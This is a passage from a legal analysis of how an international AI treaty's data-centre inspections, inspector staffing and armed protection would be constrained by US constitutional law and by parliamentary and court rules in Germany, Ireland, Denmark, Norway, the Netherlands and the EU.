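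No court has decided whether section 6 of the UN Participation Act is constitutional. Its supporters have the better legal argument when the force is small and Congress has defined its size and purpose, because Congress has then made a real choice about what to risk. Their argument weakens as the force or the list of possible targets grows. For an AI agreement, Congress could approve the inspectors and the testing cluster without an end date, and any armed protection for two years at a time. A President who wanted to renew the armed protection would then have to win a majority in Congress.

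## Inspections, private laboratories and international officials under the US Constitution

An Act of Congress could let officials enter American data centres and collect their records, but the Constitution limits how they may use that power against a private company. An international body cannot avoid those limits by going to the company directly. Sofi (2026), in *The World Has Arms Control Regimes, But AI Companies Are Not Answering*, points out that the OPCW, despite its long experience with chemical weapons, cannot make a company in San Francisco submit its evaluations of an AI model. The Chemical Weapons Convention binds governments. To comply with an AI agreement, the United States would likewise have to compel its own companies to cooperate.

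### What the government can take from a company

The example clause requires reports, a testing cluster and twenty inspectors, and the reports are the easiest of these to compel. In 1950 the Supreme Court upheld an order that made salt producers report how they were complying with an earlier ruling against them. It held that an agency may demand information from a company if the demand is reasonably definite, relevant and within the agency's authority. A corporation cannot refuse on the ground that the figures might incriminate it, because the privilege against self-incrimination protects only people.

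Officials should also be able to obtain power data. In 2018 a federal appeals court found that a city-owned utility in Illinois conducted a search when it recorded households' electricity use every fifteen minutes, but that the search was reasonable because the city wanted the data to run its grid and not to prosecute anyone. A data centre's total consumption reveals much less about anybody's private life, although a company would have a stronger objection if officials used the readings mainly to find crimes.

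The government can requisition a computing cluster, but the Fifth Amendment requires it to pay "just compensation" when it takes private property for public use. For a temporary seizure, that normally means the market rent. Renting and vetting a cluster in advance would still be wiser.

The Thirteenth Amendment bans involuntary servitude. Congress once drafted doctors into the armed forces, but forcing a company's engineers to inspect data centres for an international body would be much harder to defend. The government would therefore have to hire the twenty inspectors or find volunteers.

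### Consent, warrants and closely regulated industries

Inspectors need no warrant if a data centre's owner lets them in. If the owner refuses, the Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable searches applies. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026) explains that a search occurs when the government physically intrudes on a protected area or violates an expectation of privacy that society recognises. Walking into a server hall would meet the first test, and reading confidential training logs would probably meet the second. The paper is about police work, such as obtaining chatbot users' data, so the best guidance on compulsory AI inspections comes from older cases about other businesses.

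In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled for Bill Barlow, who had refused to let a workplace safety inspector into his plumbing and electrical business in Idaho without a warrant. But officials could get what lawyers call an administrative warrant without evidence that Barlow had broken the law. They only had to show that they had chosen his business under a neutral inspection plan.

Closely regulated industries are the main exception to the warrant requirement. The Supreme Court has recognised four: alcohol, guns, mining and vehicle scrapyards. Inspectors may enter these businesses without a warrant if the inspections serve a substantial public interest, are necessary to the regulation, and follow a statute that limits the inspectors' discretion.

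In 2015, the Supreme Court refused to treat hotels as a closely regulated industry. Los Angeles had let police inspect guest registers without notice and threatened uncooperative hotel operators with six months in prison and a $1,000 fine, according to Justia's *Searches and Inspections in Noncriminal Cases*. The Court held that an owner must have the chance to have a neutral decision-maker review the demand before facing a penalty. According to the opinion on FindLaw, the appeals court had already treated an inspection of the registers without consent as a search of the hotels' own business records. An AI company could likewise argue that inspecting its training logs without consent is a search of its business records.

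AI developers are currently less regulated than those hotels, which needed licences and had to meet sanitary standards. Sofi notes that a few laws, such as one in California, now require frontier developers to publish their approach to risk, but these do not amount to a tradition of inspection. A future licensing system for large clusters would make the exception easier to claim. The danger posed by some models would also help. The Supreme Court observed that hotels pose no clear and significant risk to public welfare, and it would be harder for the developers of a model that could help build weapons to say the same of their work.

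Continuous monitoring goes further than inspections. The Liberty Justice Center's brief against GPS trackers on lobster boats, *Thompson v. Wilson*, argues that even a closely regulated business can be entitled to a review before it must comply. AI companies would probably make the same argument against permanent sensors. Customers also have interests at stake, because a cloud provider's logs may contain their data. Hans (2018) warned in *Curing Administrative Search Decay* that companies such as Uber and Airbnb were already giving the government more data about individuals than ever in the name of regulatory oversight.

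An AI statute that provided for warrants would be much safer from constitutional challenge than one that relied on the exception. Getting warrants would delay some inspections by a few hours, but a successful challenge to a statute without them could end inspections altogether.

### The procedure for chemical weapons inspections

Congress has already written a warrant procedure for foreign inspectors at private American sites. When the U.S. Senate (1997) approved the Chemical Weapons Convention, it attached 28 conditions, one of which required a warrant whenever an owner withheld consent. The Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998 made this requirement law, and the Act's text is now in the U.S. Code's *Title 22—Foreign Relations and Intercourse*.

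An inspection begins when the OPCW notifies the US National Authority, a role President Clinton gave to the State Department. The U.S. Code's *Authority to conduct inspections* prohibits any inspection without the National Authority's approval. The National Authority sends the owner a written notice with the inspectors' names and the reasons for choosing the site. The owner may refuse "for any reason or no reason", and officials can then ask a judge for a warrant, normally without the owner present.

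| | Routine inspection | Challenge inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Site | One that must report under the convention | Any site that another party suspects |
| Notice to the owner | Within six hours of the OPCW's notification, or as soon as possible after that | Whenever the National Authority thinks appropriate |
| Warrant if the owner refuses | Administrative | Criminal |
| What officials must show | That the convention covers the site and the OPCW followed the rules in choosing it | Probable cause to believe that a violation has occurred or is occurring |

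Anyone who wilfully obstructs an authorised inspection breaks federal law. An FBI agent accompanies the team on most visits, but the U.S. Code excludes staff of the federal environmental and workplace safety agencies, presumably to reassure companies that a treaty inspection will not lead to a pollution case.

The routine procedure would suit AI well. A statute could list every data centre above a certain size, and a judge would only have to check that the site was on the list and that the international body had followed its selection rules. The 1998 Act also allows agreements with individual plants on how they will be inspected. Congress's technology office estimated that about 10,000 American sites might qualify for chemical inspections. There are far fewer large AI data centres, so the government could realistically negotiate an agreement with each one.

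Challenge inspections would be harder because they target undeclared sites. A whistleblower's account together with records of missing chips might amount to probable cause, but a high power reading alone would not. A judge can issue a criminal warrant within hours, so most of the delay would come from gathering the evidence. A large cluster might finish a forbidden run before that evidence was ready.

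Officials might try to use the easier administrative warrant for both kinds of inspection. In May 2025 a federal court in Texas refused to allow this for an immigration raid on a workplace, as Inside Privacy's *US District Court for the Southern District of Texas Denies Use of Administrative Inspection Warrant* reports. The court reasoned that such a raid required at least the showing needed for a criminal search warrant. Other courts need not follow that ruling, but companies would cite it if Congress made unapproved training runs a crime. The statute should therefore keep routine checks on declared sites separate from criminal investigations.

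### Trade secrets and compensation

An inspector who copied a frontier model could destroy much of a company's value. In a 1984 case about a pesticide maker's test data, the Supreme Court held that trade secrets are property and that the government may owe compensation if it discloses them after promising confidentiality. It found no taking where the company had submitted data to get permission to sell its product, knowing that the government might disclose the data. An AI statute that gave companies advance notice of what inspectors could see would therefore reduce the government's liability. The extent of the reduction is uncertain, because the Court held in 2015 that selling raisins is not a special benefit that the government can grant in exchange for part of a grower's crop. A company might similarly argue that it needs nobody's permission to train a model.

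Giving inspectors physical access to data centres could also count as a taking of private property. The Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that California had taken property from farms by giving union organisers a right to enter them, but added that ordinary health and safety inspections would generally not be takings. Permanent monitoring equipment is more likely to be a taking, because in 1982 the Court treated even a small cable television installation on a landlord's building as one. Congress could reduce that risk by requiring data centres to buy and own the sensors, much as landlords must install smoke detectors.

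Before the 1998 Act passed, John Yoo, a law professor at Berkeley, pointed out in *The New Sovereignty and the Old Constitution* that if an international inspector stole a trade secret, the company could sue neither the inspector, who had immunity, nor the US government, which did not employ the inspector. The U.S. Code now lets companies sue the United States in its own courts over what OPCW inspectors do. A company must give a year's notice before suing for a taking, and during that year the government seeks redress through diplomacy. If the company then makes an initial case that an inspector took or disclosed its information, the government has to disprove it.

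The government can try to recover the money through sanctions of at least ten years on the inspector and on any foreign company that knowingly helped. If a foreign government was responsible for the leak, the President must end arms sales and most aid to that country for at least five years, though he can waive this for national security reasons. Such penalties might deter a small ally, but they would probably deter China less, because the United States already sells it no weapons.

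Compensation rules like those of the 1998 Act would make AI inspections easier for companies to accept but much riskier for the Treasury. It is difficult to prove whether a rival's model came from a stolen copy, and the government would have to prove that it did not. The government would therefore have good reason to let inspectors read sensitive code only on machines that cannot copy it.

### How the American conditions weakened reciprocity

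The 1998 Act lets the President refuse any inspection that may threaten national security. The Chemical Weapons Convention has no such exception, so a complete refusal on security grounds is incompatible with it. The convention's executive council can block a challenge inspection by a three-quarters vote if the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention, but the inspected state cannot do so alone. That state may protect sensitive installations during the visit, and it takes account of its constitutional rules on searches and property when granting access. Requiring a warrant is therefore probably compatible with the convention, though Yoo thought the wording unclear.

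The Senate also required the President to certify that no sample collected in the United States would go to a foreign laboratory. Clinton certified this in *House Document 105-77*, and Congress repeated the ban in the Act. Inspectors bring their own equipment and would rarely need an outside laboratory, but in a disputed case that laboratory's analysis could determine whether a country had cheated.

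*Stay the Course on Chemical Weapons Ban*, Amy Smithson's early 1998 article in Issues in Science and Technology, criticised both restrictions. It predicted that other countries would copy them to refuse American inspection requests or stop inspectors from analysing samples elsewhere. The Senate had just instructed the President to seek a challenge inspection urgently if another party appeared to be violating the convention in a way that threatened the United States. It thus expected other countries to accept inspections on demand, while Congress was preparing to let the President refuse them at American sites.

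The damage is hard to measure, because no party requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years. In April 2018, the United States and its allies fired missiles at sites linked to Syria's chemical weapons. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2020) quotes the arms control expert Paul Walker, who asked why Washington had not used its right to an inspection if it knew enough about the sites to bomb them. There are many possible reasons it did not, including distrust of Syria, so the episode does not show that the American exceptions were to blame.

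The conditions may also have been necessary for the United States to join the convention, which won only seven more votes in the Senate than it needed. In a statement published by the Acronym Institute, Clinton promised to implement the conditions but insisted that a condition cannot change the division of powers under the Constitution.

A security exception would do more harm for AI than it did for chemical weapons, because so many of the largest data centres are in the United States and China. If both countries could refuse inspections on security grounds, the agreement would hardly cover the sites that matter most. The example clause has no security exception, so the United States would be in breach if a President withheld a chip report on those grounds. Instead of allowing such refusals, Congress could let officials hide specified military work during a visit, while still giving inspectors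 enough access to measure the size of a training run.

An AI agreement could more easily tolerate a ban on sending samples abroad. The equivalent rule would stop copies of models and code from leaving the country, which most companies would demand anyway. But a testing cluster in Britain could not then be used to check an American model, so other states would have to help build and guard one in the United States.

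Congress should not copy the 1998 Act's list of protected information either. The Act bars inspectors from examining research data and most sales data unless the convention requires it. An AI company's training logs could count as research data, and they are the main records an inspector would come to read.

### Foreign inspectors and the Appointments Clause

Yoo objected mainly that the convention gave federal power to people whom no American official could dismiss. Under the Appointments Clause, the President appoints "Officers of the United States" with the Senate's consent, although Congress may let the President alone, the courts or department heads appoint lesser officers. The Supreme Court held in 1976 that anyone who exercises "significant authority pursuant to the laws of the United States" is such an officer. Yoo argued that OPCW staff met this test because they chose which American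 sites to search and searched them, and federal law punished anyone who obstructed them. He also argued that voters could not hold anyone responsible if the staff abused that power.

The Justice Department replied that the clause governs how federal officials must be appointed and does not apply to people outside the federal government. Yoo answered that Congress could then avoid the clause by giving federal powers to private groups. It could, for example, have given Common Cause, a campaign group, the power to enforce election law. His answer is persuasive for private citizens whom Congress chooses to empower, but less so for international staff, whose posts come from a treaty and who serve many governments at once. In 2018 the Supreme Court repeated that an officer must hold a continuing position established by law, which gives the Justice Department some further support.

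Yoo was writing about bills, and the Act that eventually passed removed much of the problem. American officials must authorise every inspection, a judge decides whether inspectors may enter against the owner's wishes, and the President can reject an individual inspector without judicial review. OPCW staff still select the sites and decide what to examine once inside. No court has ruled on whether this is constitutional. A challenge to similar powers for trade panels under the North American Free Trade Agreement failed in 1997 because the claimants lacked standing.

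Foreign inspectors who visit an American data centre under the example clause should therefore work under a federal officer with a warrant. The officer would give orders to the company, and the inspectors would examine the evidence and report to the international body. The power to reject individual inspectors needs limits, however, because under the 1998 Act the President must give great weight to any risk to the country's security or "economic well-being", and a President could apply those words to every Chinese inspector. The body could replace any rejected inspectors with people from countries that both sides trusted, since the example clause provides twenty inspectors from each state.

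### Decisions made abroad

A broader objection is that an international body able to change the rules after ratification would bind American lawmakers to decisions they had never approved. Curtis Bradley, a specialist in foreign relations law, argued in 2003 that such delegations strain the constitutional structure, and proposed that courts presume an international body's decisions have no domestic force until American institutions carry them out. Golove, in *The new confederalism*, defended treaty delegations with evidence that Americans in the founding period accepted that sovereign states could form leagues and confederations. Oona Hathaway of Yale emphasises consent, since a state that delegates power by its own lawful procedure is using its sovereignty and can usually limit or withdraw that power.

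Letting outsiders decide legal disputes causes similar unease. *International Adjudicators and Judicial Independence* describes a hypothetical statute that lets a panel of environmental law professors conclusively decide disputes under the Clean Air Act. It considers the statute clearly unconstitutional and asks whether a treaty can give an international court the same power.

American courts have mostly taken Bradley's approach, as the Supreme Court did with ICJ judgments in *Medellín*. A federal appeals court had already applied similar reasoning in *NRDC v. EPA* (2006), which concerned the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to protect the ozone layer. The treaty's parties meet regularly to decide how much of certain chemicals each country may still use. For 2005 they allowed the United States a quantity of methyl bromide, a pesticide, for crops with no good alternative to it. The Natural Resources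 Defense Council sued the Environmental Protection Agency, alleging that its rules allowed more than the parties' decisions permitted while farmers still had old stocks.

The court rejected the claim. If decisions made after ratification automatically became American law, Congress would have handed lawmaking power to an international body, which would raise serious constitutional questions. The court avoided those questions by reading the decisions as international commitments that American judges do not enforce. It did not hold that Congress could never give such decisions legal force.

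A vote of the AI body's council would probably have the same status. The President could respond by sending federal inspectors, but nobody could sue a company for ignoring the vote. If the council wanted reports every 30 days instead of every 90, a federal agency would have to change the domestic rule. Congress already uses this arrangement for drugs. When a UN commission brings a new narcotic under international control, the Attorney General must control it in the United States too, but chooses the category. A Supreme Court decision of June 2025 also favours such an arrangement. The Court allowed a private company to help run a telephone subsidy fund because a federal agency made the final decisions.

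The Senate would probably also want a say in changes to the treaty. When it approved the Chemical Weapons Convention, it required the President to submit every amendment for its consent and to report on any proposal to add a chemical to the controlled lists. The MIRI draft's rule that amendments need no further ratification would be very hard to get through the Senate.

### State and local officials

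In *Printz v. United States* (1997), the Supreme Court struck down part of a gun control law that required local police chiefs to run background checks on handgun buyers. It held, by five votes to four, that Congress cannot order state or local officials to administer a federal programme. Yoo notes that the Court was also concerned that the President could not properly supervise local officials who carried out federal law.

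Some scholars think a treaty might allow what *Printz* forbids, because *Missouri v. Holland* lets Congress carry out treaties in areas otherwise left to the states. Opponents deny that a treaty can enlarge Congress's powers, as the Cato Institute and its allies argued in their brief for Carol Anne Bond. The Supreme Court has not settled the question, so an AI statute should not rely on the treaty argument.

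The example clause can mostly avoid the problem. Congress can require privately owned power companies to report directly. The law is less clear for city-owned utilities, which matter because one supplies xAI's Colossus data centre in Memphis. In 2000 the Supreme Court upheld a privacy law that regulated both states and private companies as owners of databases, so a reporting rule for all electricity suppliers would have a good chance of surviving a legal challenge. State regulators hold other useful records, such as building permits and applications for backup generators. Congress could pay the states to share these, though a state could decline the money.

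### Americans under foreign direction

The example clause would also put twenty Americans at the disposal of an international body. If they were soldiers, the President's role as commander-in-chief would limit how much control he could give up. A directive that Clinton signed in 1994 distinguishes command from operational control, and successive governments have found the distinction useful. The President always keeps command, including the power to discipline troops and withdraw them, but may temporarily place them under a foreign commander's operational control for a specific mission. American regiments had already fought under French generals in 1918. When Congress tried to restrict such arrangements under the UN in the mid-1990s, the Justice Department called the attempt unconstitutional.

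Individual soldiers have had little success resisting them. In 1995 Michael New, an army medic, refused to wear UN insignia for a mission in Macedonia. A court-martial convicted him of disobeying a lawful order, and the highest military court upheld the conviction in 2001.

Civilian inspectors would raise fewer constitutional problems. Abroad, they would work under the AI agreement and the host country's law, and would not exercise federal power over Americans. The international body could decide which sites they visited and what they examined, while the US government remained their employer.

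The Senate might still limit how American AI inspectors prepared and what they could share. Its chemical weapons resolution requires an agreement to share costs before the United States spends new research money on improving the OPCW's inspections, including on training inspectors. It also bars the United States from giving the OPCW intelligence unless procedures are in place to protect sources, although the head of intelligence can waive this requirement case by case. Under similar conditions, American AI inspectors might arrive on time but be unable to explain why a site looked suspicious.

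The power to withdraw staff is the larger weakness. A President could meet the 72-hour deadline by sending all twenty inspectors and then recall them the next day. The example clause should treat an early recall as a refusal, so that it would be lawful only on one of the listed grounds.

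## Parliaments and courts in other states

An American President can recall inspectors, and Germany's parliament can recall soldiers. Denmark and Norway require very large majorities before an international body may exercise state powers, and European courts have struck down measures that governments took to obey the UN. These rules restrict armed enforcement much more than monitoring. None would stop a government from promising the twenty civilian inspectors in the example clause, but several would affect who may give orders to companies and how quickly soldiers could arrive to protect an inspection. A government that failed to deliver because of such a rule would still break the treaty, since Article 27 of the Vienna Convention does not accept domestic law as an excuse.

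### Germany's vote on each deployment

The German Federal Constitutional Court ruled in July 1994 that the government needs the approval of the Bundestag, the elected chamber, for each armed deployment abroad. The Basic Law, Germany's constitution, contains no general rule requiring this, so the court derived one from the constitution's provisions on the armed forces. Two parliamentary groups had challenged German participation in operations in Somalia, the Adriatic and the airspace over Bosnia. The court also held that Germany may join UN forces, even those with a mandate to use coercion, because the Basic Law lets it enter systems of collective security. According to the court's *Press Release No. 29/1994* (1994), the Bundestag decides by simple majority, generally in advance, and the government then settles the details.

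A treaty duty does not replace this vote. If an armed attack on a NATO ally triggered the duty of mutual defence, the Bundestag would still have to approve sending German troops, according to *Parliamentary authorization of the deployment of armed forces abroad* (2025), a note by its research service, the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages. The note adds that a refusal would probably conflict with the NATO treaty. Likewise, if Germany promised an armed unit to an AI body, the Bundestag could lawfully refuse to send it and thereby put Germany in breach.

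Germany's *Parlamentsbeteiligungsgesetz*, the law on parliamentary participation, sets out how the Bundestag approves military deployments abroad (Bundesministerium der Justiz und für Verbraucherschutz, 2005). The government's request must state the mission's task, area, legal basis, duration and cost, and the maximum number of soldiers. The Bundestag can approve or reject the request but cannot amend it. In an emergency, the government may send troops before asking for approval, but it must end the deployment if the Bundestag refuses. The Bundestag can also withdraw its approval later.

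These votes are routine. In October 2026 the Bundestag extended a naval mission in the Red Sea, capped at 350 soldiers, and a UN mission in South Sudan, according to Deutschlandfunk's *Bundeswehr-Einsätze im Roten Meer und Südsudan verlängert* (2026).

Other large European states give their governments more freedom to use military force. France's constitution requires the government to inform parliament within three days of the start of a military intervention, and to seek approval only if it lasts more than four months. British governments have sometimes let the House of Commons vote on military action, but no statute requires them to.

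### How allies can rely on shared units

Germany provides about a third of the personnel for NATO's own fleet of AWACS radar aircraft, and the fleet could not operate for long without them. In 2014 the Bundestag asked a commission under Volker Rühe, a former defence minister, how to protect parliament's rights while armed forces became more dependent on one another. Two opposition parties, the Left and the Greens, refused to take part, so the commission had only the twelve members chosen by the governing parties.

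The Bundestag's *Final Report by the Commission* (2015) found that parliament had approved all 138 requests since the 1994 ruling. Allies nonetheless doubted that Germany would always supply its share, mainly because in 2011 it withdrew its AWACS crews as NATO intervened in Libya and at first kept them out of the mission in Afghanistan. The government made both decisions without a vote in the Bundestag.

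The perfect record probably makes the system look more reliable than it is, because a government that expects to lose can avoid asking. The commission also heard of a few cases, several of them UN requests at short notice, in which the government had not sought approval because a full parliamentary procedure seemed out of proportion to a very small deployment. An AI body's request for three army computer specialists could easily be turned down for the same reason.

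Under the 2005 law's simpler procedure for small missions, a request counts as approved after seven days unless one parliamentary group or five per cent of the members demands a debate. The Left had made clear that it would always demand one, and by 2015 the Bundestag had approved only four requests this way, none of them after 2006. The ordinary procedure is slower still, since only 56 of the first 100 requests under the law received a decision within 16 days. Even an unopposed request under the simpler procedure would miss the example clause's 72-hour deadline, so the government would have to use its emergency power.

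The commission considered letting the Bundestag approve the use of particular units in advance, for a fixed period and for missions not yet known. It rejected this, partly because it doubted that such approval would be constitutional. Members of parliament could not judge the danger of an unknown mission or explain it to the public. It added that Germany's reliability would in any case depend on continuing political support. The American UN Participation Act, by contrast, allows approval in advance.

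The commission proposed an annual report to the Bundestag on the shared units that allies depend on, including what would happen to a mission if Germany did not take part. This would have made a refusal more embarrassing without making it unlawful. The governing parties introduced a bill based on the recommendations in 2016, but it lapsed at the 2017 election.

In 2015, the commission knew of no NATO or EU state prepared to guarantee the availability of its military units under international law. EU states have since accepted fixed quotas for border guards, but the finding is still discouraging for an AI agreement that provides for armed enforcement. NATO's members train together and share a headquarters, whereas the parties to a global AI treaty would include rivals.

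### Whether unarmed inspectors would need a vote

Germany's 2005 law applies only when soldiers take part in an armed operation or are likely to. It does not cover civilian inspectors, and the Rühe commission did not want to extend the Bundestag vote to civilian or police deployments. The Bundestag would therefore vote on civilian AI inspectors when it approved the treaty, and after that only on their funding.

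Soldiers who work as inspectors are a harder case. In early 2003, shortly before the invasion of Iraq, AWACS aircraft with German crew members began monitoring Turkish airspace. The German government considered the flights routine and did not ask the Bundestag for approval. The Federal Constitutional Court (2008) ruled that it should have, because there was a concrete expectation that the crews would become involved in fighting. The aircraft carry no weapons, but the court noted that they can direct fighter aircraft.

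The commission concluded from the court's decisions that reconnaissance counts as involvement in an armed operation if it directly guides that operation, but general observation does not. On this reading, the Bundestag would not need to approve sending an army engineer to count chips in a declared data centre. It would probably have to approve if the same engineer located a hidden cluster for another country's aircraft to bomb, as the MIRI draft would allow in extreme cases. Approval could be needed even if the engineer worked safely in Germany, because the commission thought that unarmed personnel can be involved without being in danger. An AI treaty should therefore keep its inspectors separate from anyone who plans or carries out attacks.

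The commission also wanted the law to presume that unarmed or lightly armed observer missions need no vote, but this proposal lapsed with the others. Ministers still tend to be cautious when it is unclear whether a vote is needed. Cicero's *Die Bundeswehr demonstriert wieder ihre parlamentarische Lähmung*, an opinion article, complains that the defence and foreign ministers insisted on a mandate before sending two ships to help clear mines from the Strait of Hormuz. It argues that the 1994 ruling does not require a mandate for every small support mission. The case for a vote is much clearer for minehunters in a war zone than for engineers in a server hall, but a cautious ministry might hesitate to send soldiers to either without one.

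It can also be unclear whether an agreement needs new approval if it expands after parliament has approved it. Article 59 of Germany's Basic Law requires the legislature's approval for treaties that regulate the country's political relations or require legislation. In 1994 the Federal Constitutional Court split four to four on whether NATO's new missions had changed its founding treaty enough to need fresh approval. According to a translated extract of the ruling from the German Historical Institute, the court also said that the government need not use a treaty for every politically important step abroad. A German government might therefore accept a wider role for an AI body without returning to the Bundestag, but the opposition could challenge it in court. The AI treaty should specify which changes need new approval, such as a new duty to supply staff, and which do not, such as an updated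 list of chips.

### Ireland's triple lock

Under the "triple lock" in Irish law, Ireland may send more than 12 soldiers to an international force only with a UN mandate, government approval and a vote in the Dáil, the lower house of parliament. An AI body outside the UN that asked Ireland for a platoon would therefore first need a mandate from the Security Council or the General Assembly.

The Irish government is trying to remove the UN's role in approving Irish deployments. Its bill passed a first major vote in October by 79 votes to 71, according to The Irish Times' *Triple lock Bill passes Dáil vote amid Opposition anger over curtailed debate* (2026). The defence minister, Helen McEntee, called it "absolutely crazy" that the Security Council's five permanent members have a say over these deployments. This overstates their power a little, because under the Law Reform Commission's *Defence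 (Amendment) Act 2006* (2006), a resolution of the General Assembly, where no state has a veto, is also enough. But the Assembly has very rarely set up a force, so Ireland usually depends on the Council.

McEntee also points out that the Council has created no new peacekeeping mission since 2014. RTÉ's *Legislation to remove Triple Lock expected to be enacted* reports that she cited Ireland's recent withdrawal from Operation IRINI, an EU naval mission in the Mediterranean, as another reason for change.

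Opponents believe the triple lock protects Irish neutrality and want a referendum. The best argument for one comes from Donnchadh Ó Laoghaire of Sinn Féin. He recalled that Irish voters first rejected the EU's Nice and Lisbon treaties and that many changed their minds after assurances that the triple lock would stay (The Irish Times, *Opposition TDs call for referendum on proposed scrapping of triple lock*, 2026). The government replies that it is removing a restriction Ireland placed on itself and that neutrality does not depend on the lock.

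Nine members of Fianna Fáil, one of the governing parties, backed an amendment to require a General Assembly resolution instead. The Irish Times' *Triple lock Bill won't change in a way that 'ties our hands'* (2026) reports that McEntee refused to replace one possible block with another and expected the bill to become law by the end of the year. Head Topics' *Irish Peace Enforcement Troops Still Require UN Mandate Under New Defence Bill* reports that she has since offered a compromise, under which governments would have to consider any relevant General Assembly resolution and the law would state expressly that peace enforcement still requires a UN mandate.

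The bill would also raise the number of soldiers the government can send without a Dáil vote from 12 to 50, according to the Oireachtas' *Defence (Amendment) Bill 2026 Explanatory Memorandum* (2026). Sending twenty soldiers to guard AI inspectors now requires all three approvals. Under the bill, the government could approve this by itself if the soldiers belonged to a peacekeeping or conflict-prevention force that respected the UN Charter. A parliamentary committee had recommended more caution, including an independent legal review before any deployment with an international force, according to the Oireachtas' *Joint Committee on Defence and National Security publishes report on pre-legislative scrutiny* (2025). If such a review took weeks rather than hours, Ireland would miss a 72-hour deadline.

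The triple lock does not apply to most inspection work. Under section 3 of the 2006 Act, the government acting alone can send members of the Defence Forces abroad for monitoring, observation, fact-finding, or inspecting equipment and facilities. It can also approve whole classes of such work in advance, for as long as it chooses. This power is very close to what the example clause needs, and the new bill keeps it. The section covers only members of the Defence Forces, so Ireland would have to provide for civilian specialists' work abroad in their employment contracts.

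### Special majorities for handing over powers

A government gives up state power if it lets the international body command companies directly, for example by ordering a data centre to grant access or stop a training run, but not if it only lends the body inspectors. The Danish and Norwegian constitutions require an unusually large majority for such a transfer of power, while the Dutch constitution usually does not.

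| Country | Rule | Votes needed if every member votes | If the majority is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | Five-sixths of all members of parliament (section 20) | 150 of 179 | A simple majority can put the transfer to a referendum |
| Norway | Three-quarters of the votes, with at least two-thirds of members present (Article 115) | 127 of 169 | The transfer fails, unless its effects are minor |
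| Netherlands | Simple majority, but two-thirds of the votes in both houses if the treaty conflicts with the constitution (Articles 91 and 92) | 76 of 150 and 38 of 75, or 100 and 50 | The treaty fails |

Denmark's five-sixths rule often leads to a referendum. In 1992, the Danish parliament supported the EU's Maastricht Treaty by 130 votes to 25, which was 20 votes short of the threshold. Voters then rejected the treaty by 50.7% to 49.3%, and accepted it a year later only after Denmark had won several exemptions. A 2014 referendum is a closer parallel to AI inspections, because it concerned a European patent court whose judgments bind companies directly. About 62% voted in favour.

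The Danish constitution also allows parliament to transfer powers only "to such extent as shall be provided by statute". In 1998 the Danish Supreme Court upheld Denmark's EU membership under this rule, but held that an international organisation may not decide the extent of its own powers. The MIRI draft would probably fail this test if it gave the international body direct powers over Danish companies, because the United States and China could expand the draft's rules without Denmark's consent.

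Norway's threshold is harder to overcome because a referendum cannot replace the parliamentary vote. If all members voted, 43 could block a transfer. Parliament reached the required majority in 1992, when it approved the European Economic Area agreement by 130 votes to 35. A later dispute showed that drafters can avoid the threshold by limiting the powers transferred. In 2018 parliament approved Norway's part in the EU's energy regulation system by a simple majority, and a campaign group sued. Decisions under the system went to Norway's own energy regulator instead of directly to companies, and in 2023 the Supreme Court accepted that this transfer was limited enough for an ordinary vote.

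The Dutch case matters because the Netherlands controls ASML's exports. The Dutch parliament can give an international organisation legislative, administrative and judicial powers by simple majority. Under Article 94 of the constitution, treaty provisions that are clear enough to bind everyone override conflicting Dutch statutes. A Dutch court might therefore apply a precise reporting duty to a data centre without an implementing law, which an American court would be very unlikely to do. Penalties for breaching that duty would still need a statute.

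Ireland requires no special parliamentary majority for such transfers, but it may need a referendum. In 1987 the economist Raymond Crotty stopped the government from ratifying the Single European Act, a treaty that committed members to coordinate their foreign policies. The Irish Supreme Court held, by three votes to two, that the government could not give up its freedom to decide foreign policy without the people's consent. Voters approved a constitutional amendment within weeks. The ruling is especially relevant to standby commitments, because a promise to act whenever an international council votes restricts a government's freedom more than a promise to consult. A duty to lend twenty inspectors for a narrow purpose would be easier to defend than a duty to join whatever sanctions the council chose.

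The example clause binds only states, so it should not require the Danish or Norwegian supermajority. It would require one if drafters let the international body command companies directly. To avoid the delay of passing orders through a national agency, drafters could let each country opt in to direct orders through its own procedure.

### Courts that review measures taken for the UN

Cutting off exports is more likely to lead to a lawsuit than lending staff, because it harms a particular company. The litigation over UN terrorism sanctions is the best guide to how courts would handle such a case.

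In October 2001 a Security Council committee put Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, on a list of people linked to al-Qaida and the Taliban. The EU froze his European assets through a regulation, without telling him the evidence or giving him a hearing. In September 2008 the EU's Court of Justice annulled the regulation as it applied to Kadi and a Swedish foundation. It held that the EU had violated their rights to a hearing and to effective review by a court, and had restricted Kadi's property without proper safeguards.

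The judges stressed that they were reviewing the EU's regulation, not the Security Council's resolution. The resolution therefore still bound the member states, and Article 103 of the UN Charter still gave it priority over their other treaties. For a while, European governments faced the prospect of having to freeze assets under UN law without a valid EU measure for doing so.

The court left the freeze in force for up to three months to avoid an immediate gap. The European Commission used this time to send Kadi a summary of the reasons for listing him, consider his reply and put him back on the list. He sued again and won in 2010. The Court of Justice upheld that ruling in 2013 because the EU had produced no evidence for the allegations against him. By then the UN had removed him from its own list.

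The Security Council also changed its procedure. In December 2009 it created an independent ombudsperson, whom people on the al-Qaida list can ask for a review. Since 2011 the ombudsperson's recommendation to remove someone has taken effect unless the sanctions committee unanimously rejects it or one of the committee's members refers the case to the full Council. *Kadi* made these reforms much more urgent, though it was not the only reason for them.

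If an AI body wanted the EU to cut off chips to companies it named, it would need similar safeguards from the start. The EU could stop shipments before giving reasons and inviting a reply, so that the company had no time to stockpile. Using intelligence as evidence would be harder. In 2013 the court accepted that security may justify withholding evidence from the person concerned, but it wanted judges to see that evidence. If they could not, the court would decide only on what the EU had disclosed. The third-party rule could therefore defeat a cut-off based on another country's satellite images. The court needed only one sufficient reason, backed by adequate evidence, to uphold a listing, so an AI body should base each listing on at least one fact it can prove openly, such as a shipping record.

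Britain's problem was a lack of clear authority from Parliament. Under the United Nations Act 1946, ministers can make whatever orders they consider "necessary or expedient" to carry out Security Council decisions under Article 41, without a vote in Parliament. In 2006 the Treasury used the Act to freeze the assets of terrorism suspects so completely that they and their families needed permission for basic spending. Several men challenged the orders in the Supreme Court in *Ahmed v HM Treasury*.

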